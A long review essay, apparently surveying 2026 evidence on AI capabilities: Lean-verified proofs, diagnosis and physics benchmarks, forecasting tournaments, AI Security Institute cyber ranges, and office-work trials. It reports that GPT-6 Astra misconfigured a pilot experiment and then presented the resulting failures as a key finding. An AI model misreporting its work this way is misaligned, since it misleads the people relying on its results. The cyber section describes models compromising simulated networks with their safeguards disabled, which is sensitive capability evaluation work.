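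On November 24 OpenAI released a 111-page paper showing that no method of matrix multiplication can have an exponent below 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains how this fits with the result that 9/4 is achievable, and reports that Lean has checked the exponent but not the whole paper. Proving that 9/4 is achievable only requires producing a method, and within three weeks Shpilka (2026) had written one out in full in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. The November result covers every possible method, including those no one has thought of, so nobody could test it by running examples, which makes the formal proof more important. An internal OpenAI model produced both results, and the people who contributed afterward mostly explained and re-proved them.

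### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that the zeta function equals zero only at a set of well-understood points and at points on one particular line. It limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out, and so limits the error in a standard formula for counting them. There are about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, and under the hypothesis the formula can be off by at most about 1.1 million. People can check a case that small by direct counting, but a proof extends the guarantee to numbers of any size.

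On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released what he says is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, with no written paper. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that it is over 250,000 pages long. Reading that at 20 pages an hour, full time, would take about six years.

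Other mathematicians confirmed the proof in a day because they didn't have to read it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through Buzzard's four questions. Alpöge could not have worded the statement to suit his argument, because others had written it in Mathlib before the proof existed, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files was exactly the one in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

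*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the checks made on the proof. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof adds no extra assumptions. One independent checker verified the whole proof in less than 28 minutes. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent.

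People were certain that the hypothesis is true well before anyone understood why. KIberblick noted on November 22 that no one had yet understood the proof. A 76,000-line version followed on November 25, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein's computer checks confirmed that one too. It is less than 1/200 the length of the earlier one, so people have a much better chance of learning something from it.

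Claude's share of the proof is harder to determine. Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." In August, Anthropic reported that it had asked Claude to work on the hypothesis, and that Claude had failed to prove it but found a related new result. Alpöge and a colleague worked out what that result meant, and Claude helped another employee formalize it. Comparing the two attempts only partly clarifies Claude's role, because between August and November the models improved and Alpöge became more involved, and no public information separates the two effects. The proof shows what a leading expert can do with Claude, but not whether Claude could have proved the hypothesis for a stranger who simply typed in the problem.

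### The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture

The surface of a cube can be bent into the surface of a ball without tearing, so mathematicians say the two match continuously. A smooth match is stricter and allows no corners or creases, so that calculus works the same way on both shapes. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was that any smooth space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly.

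*GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) sets out the history of the problem. Stephen Smale settled the Poincaré conjecture for five dimensions and above in 1961, Michael Freedman settled the continuous version in four dimensions in 1982, and Grigori Perelman settled three dimensions in 2002–2003, which left only the smooth version in four dimensions open. In six papers dated December 4, an internal OpenAI model disproved that version by constructing "exotic" spheres that match the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly.

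One such sphere is enough to disprove the conjecture, and Lean has accepted the proof that one exists. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) points out that the papers also say there are infinitely many.

The papers take two routes to exotic spheres. The one with a Lean proof uses monopoles, a tool that geometers borrowed from physics. The other uses "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich had invented to tell four-dimensional spaces apart. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted to see the model complete that line of work, but noted that without a Lean proof "maybe it is nonsense", and started a public project to write one. People supplied the question and many of the tools, and the model found an argument that the tools' inventors had missed.

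### What the successes leave out

Laboratories announce the problems their models solve and rarely mention the ones they don't. Although this matters little for whether AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis, which one valid proof would answer, it makes it hard to estimate how likely a model is to solve the next problem. First Proof allows a better estimate because its ten problems were fixed in advance and OpenAI published every attempt, which gives a success rate of about half.

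OpenAI described its August results as "a selection" and put the total cost of finding them at roughly $2,000 in tokens, or $200 each. Willison (2026), who read the figure as the cost per problem, noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had paid to try without solving. If the model had tried 100 problems at $200 each and solved ten, OpenAI would have spent $20,000, or $2,000 per solution. That is still cheap compared with a year of a mathematician's time. But a model that solves 10% of the problems it tries is a very different tool from one that solves 90%, and the announcement is compatible with either rate.

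*OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that each result in the October release took as much compute as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Such figures are rare, and they may leave out failed attempts and staff time. Without compute figures, it is hard to tell whether models are getting better at mathematics or laboratories are spending more on it. The distinction matters for predicting next year's progress because spending can't keep multiplying indefinitely.

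### Whether the methods will carry over to other fields

The mathematical results have led some people, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, to change their forecasts of AI in general. The more the models' success relies on features of mathematics that other work lacks, the less the results justify such changes.

Those who expect the skill to spread can point out that the models didn't start with Lean. People graded the model's Olympiad answers, which were in ordinary language, and most of the October manuscripts had no formal proof. If those manuscripts hold up, the model can sustain a long, original argument without a program to correct it, as scientists and lawyers must. Models already do well on calculations in theoretical physics, a closely related field. AI may also make other fields more like mathematics. Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem would once have taken people years, and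 the same ability could let programmers state exactly what software must do and have a computer check that it does.

The opposing argument is that success at formal proof depends on good feedback. A 17-million-line proof with one mistake per million lines would contain about 17 mistakes, any of which could invalidate the proof. Lean reports each mistake immediately, and the model can try again as often as its budget allows. Judgment tasks, such as writing a business plan, offer no such feedback, which also makes them harder to train for. One of the developers of the 2025 Olympiad model told Scientific American that the tasks people associate with human-level AI "won't be easy to judge as correct or not".

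Mathematics also has exact questions. The Riemann hypothesis had been open since 1859 and could be stated precisely in Mathlib. In most research and nearly all office work, by contrast, much of the difficulty is deciding what to ask, and some of the necessary information is available only in a laboratory or from a colleague. The models' weak results on METR's judgment tasks in November are consistent with this argument.

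The evidence so far suggests that the gains in mathematics will spread to some fields but not all. Fields with exact questions and easily checked answers, such as programming, cryptography and chip design, should see similar gains, probably soon. The proofs are weak evidence about judgment tasks because they don't test what makes those tasks hard. The unformalized October manuscripts could change this assessment. As mathematicians and their AI systems work through them, the share found to be wrong will show how reliable a model's reasoning is when no one checks it.

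## AI and professionals compared in medicine, physics, forecasting and computer security

Most professions have no standard as clear as the validity of a proof, so researchers compare AI systems with practitioners who do the same work. In comparisons published between September and December 2026, AI outperformed doctors and matched professional forecasters. It also did physics and computer security work that takes experts hours or days. The test conditions helped the AI much more in some of these comparisons than in others.

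### Diagnosing patients one question at a time

On October 22, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a scaffold that lets a language model diagnose patients step by step. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases. Physicians were right in 36% with textbooks and online references and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

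An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), describes the design. The hard cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes puzzling cases to teach doctors. The player, human or AI, starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper holds the case file and reveals a finding only when the player asks for it. If the player orders a test that the real doctors never ran, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the player was on the wrong track. Another model grades the diagnosis and counts it as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the true one.

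The simulation works well as a game. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and found none that gave away the diagnosis. Other physicians disagreed with the automatic grader on only five of 112 diagnoses.

MAI-DxO has one model play five doctors. One ranks the likeliest diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches costs and one checks for consistency. 字母榜 (2026), in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名*, describes a patient with weak legs, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own investigated nerve disease and missed the cause. MAI-DxO identified that the patient had had a gastric bypass and ate little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and found scurvy. With a strong model, though, this setup reduces costs more than it improves accuracy. In the 2025 version, it raised o3's score only from 78.6% to 81.9%, but cut the cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735 a case.

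The 21 physicians in the 2025 study, 17 primary care doctors and four hospital generalists, worked in the US or UK and had a median of 12 years' experience. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports TechCrunch's objection that the October study also used general physicians, whereas hospitals give such cases to specialists or teams. This is a serious limitation, and Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether a whole team would be the better comparison. The result on the hard cases shows how much a family doctor might gain from such a tool, but not whether the tool would outperform a hospital's specialists or teams.

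The system's lead shrinks from 47 points to 33 on the emergency cases, which are a better guide to ordinary practice. Even there, questioning the gatekeeper is much easier than questioning a patient, because the gatekeeper answers accurately and in clinical language, while a patient may forget things or be too ill to talk. The simulation also leaves out the wait for test results and the pain of procedures such as biopsies.

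None of the patients in the journal's hard cases was healthy, so the researchers couldn't measure false alarms. A system can do very well on these cases and still raise many of them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 people with some symptom have a rare disease, and a system detects it in 8 of them but also wrongly diagnoses it in 5% of the others. It would diagnose about 58 people, and only 8 of them, or 14%, would have the disease.

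In a study published in April, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested AI in conditions closer to practice. They used the records of real emergency patients and graded diagnoses at three points between arrival and admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). At the first point, OpenAI's o1, already an old model by then, was right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two attending physicians, according to expert reactions collected by the Science Media Centre. With only 76 patients, the lead over the better physician was about nine cases and could partly be luck. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and physicians will assess the patients independently.

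### Physics calculations for a few dollars

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems from specialists, on subjects from fluid flow to cosmology. Most require applying a known technique to a case that nobody has published. One concerns the Page time, a quantity in theories of how black holes release information. The solver has to find an existing paper on a similar problem in five dimensions, adapt its equations to four dimensions and solve them numerically. This took one of the physicists who wrote that paper about a day, and other experts would probably have needed several. Nearly every problem has an answer that is a number or a sequence of numbers, which is hard to guess and can be graded by a program.

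| Model | Correct with web search | Correct without | Cost per correct answer, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 | $2.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $5.23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $2.79 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $1.39 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $14.84 |

Many of the problems depend on formulas from the literature, but web search made little difference, evidently because the leading models have memorized much of that literature. Each agent ran only once on each problem, and a score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate from 89% to almost 100%.

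No physicists sat the test, so the human side of the comparison is an estimate that a typical problem takes a world expert about a day or less. The study did produce some evidence about human accuracy by accident. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but the experts then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model had been right each time. Checking only the disagreements can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nobody would have noticed if an expert and the model had made the same mistake, which was possible because some of the experts used AI to help solve their problems.

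Other physics tests also have faulty answer keys, as MMLU and FrontierMath did. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), in which experts re-graded models' answers, found broken evaluations and reported that the leading benchmarks were close to saturation.

A correct number can also come from a bad argument. *PHYRD* (2026) tests the derivation, using 63 problems whose answer is a published result and 43 that change the theoretical conditions behind one. The remaining failures include missing arguments, mistakes about the structure of a theory, and algebra slips.

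TheoPhysEval also starts late in the research process, after someone has found a good question and turned it into a calculation. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, agents are poor at replacing a problem that is too hard with a simpler one that is just as interesting, and the problems agents propose tend to focus on dull details. Chandra and colleagues did not measure this, but their impressions agree with METR's finding that models are weaker at judgment tasks.

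### How forecasters earn points

A forecaster's record means little without knowing how hard the questions were. As Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, anyone can be right every time about whether the sun will rise. Metaculus, a forecasting website, therefore scores people and bots against one another on the same questions. With two forecasters, its Peer score is

score = 100 × ln(p / q)

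where p is the probability that one forecaster gave to what actually happened and q is the probability that the other gave. With more forecasters, the score is the average over all the rivals. Suppose Ana gives a bill an 80% chance of passing and Ben gives it 60%. If it passes, Ana gains 100 × ln(0.8 / 0.6), or 29 points. If it fails, she loses 69, because she gave failure only half the probability that Ben did. If the true chance is 70%, the two come out about even in the long run.

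In spring 2025, a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 20 points per question. This means the professionals typically gave 22% more probability to what happened, for example 73% where the bots gave 60%. If the teams were equally good, the odds of such a result arising by chance would be one in 100,000, according to Wilson and Bash's *Q2 AI Benchmark Results* (2025). By spring 2026 the lead had almost disappeared. On questions from May to August 2026 it was 0.26 points, which is like giving 60.2% instead of 60%. Ben Wilson calls this a statistical tie in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December.

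Updating forecasts as news comes in is part of a forecaster's job, but Metaculus (2026) does not require it of bots in this tournament, so the tie is weak evidence of who would follow a developing story better. The tournament also compares teams, and combining ten forecasts cancels out some of their errors, for bots as well as for people. Astral Codex Ten still put AI far behind the professionals as of May 2026, probably because it was looking at individual models. Metaculus ranks individual models with one fixed prompt, as its *FutureEval* explains, while developers build their own scaffolds for the tournament bots.

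AFP (2026) reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September. The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. The rise was sudden. In the spring Cup, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one of the better bots came 33rd among 1,130 people. It was also 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, so everyone who beat it belonged to that small group. A high rank evidently depends on answering most of the questions, which takes a bot very little effort and a person many evenings. One Cup is also a small sample. The tie with the professionals is better evidence that AI has caught up, since it has now appeared in two successive seasons.

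A second forecasting test gives a similar result but is open to a stronger objection. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Some of the questions come with the current price from a prediction market, which is already a good forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten the price they were given, so a bot could have matched nearly all of them by copying it. On those questions, parity may only mean that the people and the AI models could both rely on the market price.

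### Breaking into simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute builds imitation company networks and tests whether a model can take one over without human help. A 32-step exercise called The Last Ones takes human professionals about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. The institute concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems to which it already had access. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of the model finished it in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance.

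The institute's December 1 report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, describes a much harder test on a hardened network whose designers had not deliberately planted a way in. Both models compromised the network in every completed run and did original security research in the process. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model in the summer, never succeeded.

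Several conditions made this easier than a real attack. A setup error gave the models more starting access than the institute had intended. No one was defending the network, whereas a company's security staff might have noticed a model and shut it out. The institute also switched off the models' safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking. The December result therefore measures what the models can do, which is more than most customers could get them to do.

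The models have still clearly improved since April, because they beat the network even though hardening it should have made it more difficult. The extra access makes it hard to say how much they improved. Tests on real software and hardware show that the models still have limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model succeeded on 39% of hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category.

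### What makes a comparison fair

A fair comparison needs enough of the right people. *AgentClinic*, another simulation of diagnosis, used three physicians, who scored 54%, plus or minus 28.5 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62%, which could be far above or well below a typical doctor's score. Averages can mislead even in larger groups. The best of the 21 physicians in Microsoft's 2025 study scored 41%, twice the mean. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* has a better design. Ten physicians, from the newly licensed to one with 15 years' experience, worked on cases under the same conditions as the AI, so readers can see which kind of doctor the AI resembles.

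Both sides should also have the tools and time they would have at work. In Microsoft's 2025 study, physicians couldn't look anything up, because the cases are online. In the October study, the physicians who could use references scored 14 points higher than those who couldn't. The physicians in Microsoft's study had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to finish as many cases as possible. They spent an average of 12 minutes on each, less than a doctor would normally spend on a baffling patient.

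Many professionals now have AI tools, so comparisons should include a third group of people working with a model. One experiment in the April *Science* study tested decisions about patients' care. Physicians scored 34% alone and 41% with GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 42%. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that the doctors may have been deferring to the AI. If so, they provided little independent check on the model, which matters to a hospital that relies on one.

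Stakes also affect behavior. A physician who knows that no patient will suffer may guess sooner, and an attacker that can't be caught has no reason to be careful. Simulations can't fully reproduce real stakes, but penalizing wrong diagnoses or adding live defenders would help.

The cost of a result includes the cost of checking it. If an attempt costs c, a check costs k and the success rate is s, a usable result costs (c + k) ÷ s on average, assuming that the check catches every error and each new attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose a physicist charges $100 for the hour it takes to check an answer to one of the TheoPhysEval problems. GPT-6 Astra, at $2.33 an attempt and 98% success, then costs about $104 per usable answer. DeepSeek's model, at 75 cents and 54%, costs about $187 despite its lower price per attempt. An expert who spent eight hours on the calculation at the same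 hourly rate would cost $800. On these assumptions, GPT-6 Astra is about eight times cheaper than the expert, compared with more than 300 times based on its price alone.

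## Trials of AI on ordinary office and software work

Office work rarely has a set of correct answers to check against. An employee has to find the right files, work out what a colleague wants and produce something the colleague can use without redoing it. AI does much worse at such work than at physics calculations, though the gap depends on the task and on who judges the result.

### A trial in Epoch AI's own office

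In November 2026, Hong tried six models on Epoch AI's own office work. None met the standard expected of an employee, not even the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The project began with an experiment that researcher Anson Ho described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* in February. He gave the best agents of the day three tasks that people at Epoch AI had done, mostly from his own work. The agents failed all three, but Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

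By October the project covered 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about as much background as a new hire would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI graded AI models' work with rubrics, or checklists of what it would expect from an employee. The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average. Epoch AI would hand over a task only if a model met every item, and its staff would have rejected or revised every piece of work the models submitted.

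The models did best on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worst where they had to use judgment or pick up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 had many samples of Epoch AI's house style, yet it designed a graphic too crowded to read easily, while an Epoch AI designer given the same assignment made a simple chart. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

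GPT-6 Astra made a worse mistake when it ran a pilot experiment on other models. It limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A careful reviewer would catch the error, but a manager who read only the conclusions might miss it.

An AI that scores 65% can therefore save less than 65% of the work. Suppose a report takes an employee ten hours, and an AI draft gets 65% of the items right. If checking the draft takes two hours and fixing the rest takes three and a half, the draft saves four and a half hours. But if the mistake is in the design of the experiment, the employee has to run it again and rewrite the conclusions, and the draft may save nothing.

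Epoch AI's standard is strict in some ways. The models could not ask questions or revise their work after comments, as a new hire can. A person's first draft might also miss a few items on the rubric. The sample is also small, with 11 tasks from one research group, and the people who set the standard were judging whether AI could replace them.

The score will also tend to understate progress over time. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Adding one perfect score to 11 tasks averaging 65% would raise the average only to 68%. But if Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that AI masters, the average could stay at 65% while AI takes over much of the office's work. The list of removed tasks is therefore worth following along with the score.

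### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in which people work mainly with information, drawn from the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing plan. The tasks take a person about seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call a tie.

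When GDPval launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under half of its comparisons with professionals. By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting 83% for GPT-5.4. AI had therefore roughly caught up with professionals on GDPval before the current models came out.

The Remote Labor Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, gives very different results. Its tasks are freelance projects that clients paid for, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Scale AI chose freelance work because each project comes with a clear brief, a price and a finished product. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, from 358 freelancers. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and paid $200, though a few large projects raise the averages to about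 25 hours and $600.

Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the human's. The best agent's rate was 2.5% when the index was released in late 2025. The last three rows below show results from July 2026, taken from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The right-hand column shows the verdict of an automated judge that the researchers tried out.

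| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% | 6 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | 18.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | |

Fable 5's result of 15.8% on 240 projects is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 21%, so the improvement since 2025 is far larger than chance could explain, though some of it came from changes to the setup. For the July results, the researchers used stronger scaffolds, let agents operate professional software with a mouse, and added a second agent that criticized each draft until the first one fixed it. They also allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two new models, because its tokens cost more. Claude Fable 5.2 would probably score higher than Fable 5, since it is two versions newer.

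These budgets affect whether anyone would use the agents. If Fable 5 cost an average of $50 per project to run, the cost per acceptable project would be about $316 before paying anyone to check the work, which is more than the median client paid a freelancer. A client who knew in advance which projects the agent could handle would pay much less per success.

### Why the scores differ so much

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare AI with professionals on paid work, and both count a tie in the AI's favor. Much of the gap between the 83% score on GDPval and the 15.8% score on the Remote Labor Index probably comes from what the worker has to produce. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, which AI produces well. Many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index end in a 3D model, a video or audio. One client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with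 a different cut of stone. Fable 5's version looked good at first, but the prongs holding the stone were too crude for a professional jeweler.

When the Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects by how long they had taken people, the models did no worse on the long ones. Current models can't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but agents can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. METR's assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI therefore fits software much better than freelance work in general, and a 40-hour horizon is a poor guide to which freelance jobs an agent can do.

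The choice of judge also affects the results. The researchers had tuned their automated judge to agree with people on older models, for which both gave rates of about 3%. On the newer models, the same judge gave rates two to three times as high as people did. In one case, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to inspect the 3D file to notice this, and agents are still weak at operating 3D software. The automated judge still ranked the models almost correctly, so automated grading is useful for comparing models but not for estimating how much work they can do. OpenAI found a smaller problem in GDPval, where its automated grader agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agreed with one another.

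Even a perfect score on either test would not mean that AI could do a whole job. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but note that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. Somebody has already decided what needs doing and gathered the materials. In *Remote Labor Index*, Epoch AI gives the index a review mark of "Not enough info", so it has not verified the index's quality.

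Kan and colleagues, who have their own benchmark, GDPx, to promote, object to selecting fields by their share of the economy, as GDPval does. They expect AI's effects to be concentrated in a few fields where better answers are worth a lot of money, and they say many ordinary tasks already don't justify the price of Fable 5.2. Their selection is better for tracking the strongest models, but estimating how much of the economy AI could affect requires the ordinary tasks too.

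Routine office procedures are another weak area. In July Artificial Analysis (2026) began testing agents in working business software for departments such as personnel and customer service. A program checks whether the databases are in the right state at the end. Claude Fable 5 led with 51%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash was one point behind, although models of their generations are much further apart on the index of general capability. The tasks involve many connected steps, and one wrong entry can make the final state wrong.

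### Gradual progress and sudden thresholds

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI progress across jobs comes in "crashing waves", where models suddenly master a narrow group of tasks, or "rising tides", where abilities improve gradually across many tasks at once. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's work on over 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. The study found little sign of crashing waves and concluded that progress mostly resembles a rising tide. It included only text-based tasks that a language model could plausibly help with, so the finding does not cover 3D design or physical work.

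A gradual rise in quality can produce a fast rise in the share of work that clients accept. Suppose the quality of an agent's work follows a bell curve across projects, and clients accept only work above a fixed standard. If that standard is two standard deviations above the average, they accept about 2.3% of projects. If the average then improves by one standard deviation, they accept about 16%. This is close to what happened on the Remote Labor Index between late 2025 and July 2026. A second improvement of the same size would raise the share to 50%, and a third would raise it to 84%.

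Real projects don't follow a bell curve this neatly. AI may remain unable to do some of them, such as music transcription, while it gets better at the rest, and the next improvement may be slower. But the example shows why a low automation rate this year is a poor reason to expect a low one next year. It also fits the October results from Epoch AI's office, where AI got two-thirds of the rubric items right but finished none of the tasks.

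### METR's trials with experienced developers

People most often use AI by working alongside it, which trials of agents working alone don't measure. The best evidence about this use comes from randomized trials. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and had them list 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for, so the two groups of tasks should have been equally hard on average.

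The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Labor uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies its users' output, and here it was 1 ÷ 1.19, or 0.84. The developers often knew their code better than the model did, and they accepted fewer than half of its suggestions. They still spent time writing prompts, waiting, and reading code they then threw away.

The result applies to models from early 2025, mostly versions of Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and is now out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the following winter, presents new data suggesting that more recent models do speed developers up meaningfully. It also warns that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

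METR thinks the true speed-up from AI was probably larger than the raw data from its follow-up study showed, because developers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, and others left out the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand. AI would cut four of them to one hour each and make no difference to the other six, saving 30% of the total time. If the developer keeps three of the four tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the remaining seven show a saving of only 11%.

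The other problem is that many developers now run several agents at once. Suppose a developer starts three tasks together, supervises an agent on each, and finishes them all four hours later. Each task would have taken three hours by hand. A researcher who times the tasks separately finds that each took four hours, a third longer than without AI. But the developer did nine hours of work in four, an uplift of 2.25.

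METR has considered other methods, such as using software to estimate from coding agents' logs how much time the agents saved. These methods don't require anyone to work without AI, but they still require an estimate of how long the person would have taken alone. They can also overstate the benefit, because people give agents jobs they would never have done themselves. If an agent builds a tool that would have taken a developer a week but was worth only an hour of the developer's effort, the saving is closer to an hour than a week.

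Changes made faster with AI may still be unusable. In a March note, METR found that software maintainers would not accept many of the repairs that pass SWE-bench's automated tests. Measures of finished code will therefore make agents look more helpful than they are, unless they also include the time spent on review.

### Why people misjudge their own savings

The developers in the 2025 trial expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterward they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, their tasks took 19% longer with AI, so a task that would have taken 100 minutes without it took 119. To see 119 minutes as a 20% saving, a developer would have to believe that the task would have taken 149 minutes without AI, which overestimates the true time by almost half.

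People usually do a task only once, with or without AI, so they have to imagine how long it would have taken the other way. Waiting for a model is also less tiring than writing code, and it is easy to mistake less effort for less time. People probably remember an agent solving a hard problem in two minutes better than they remember the many small corrections. METR's newer data supports today's users' belief that AI helps them, but surveys in which workers estimate their own hours saved are weak evidence of how much time it saves.

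### Use, profits and hiring

Many people use AI at work, but most of them don't use it much. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of US employees said in the third quarter that they use it at least a few times a year, and 16% said they use it daily. The daily figure is the better guide to how far AI has changed people's jobs, because the first figure includes people who only occasionally ask a chatbot to reword an email.

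Company accounts show less of an effect. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, from August, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. That share could stay flat even if the effect grew, because a company where AI adds 0.1% to profit counts the same as one where it adds 10%. *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* (Linford, 2026) summarizes an analysis by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that does not depend on managers' opinions. It found that neither profit margins nor inflation-adjusted revenue per worker had risen across 493 companies outside the seven largest technology firms.

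Flat margins alone are weak evidence, because competition can force companies to pass their savings on to customers. Flat revenue per worker is stronger evidence that most large companies were not yet getting much more out of each employee, though price cuts would also hold that figure down. Some of the benefit also goes directly to users. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates the US consumer surplus from generative AI at $172 billion a year by early 2026. Consumer surplus is what a product is worth to people beyond what they pay for it, so it doesn't appear in company profits.

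The figures on hiring are the most disputed. A November report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, covered by Axios in *1m+ missing jobs*, found that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

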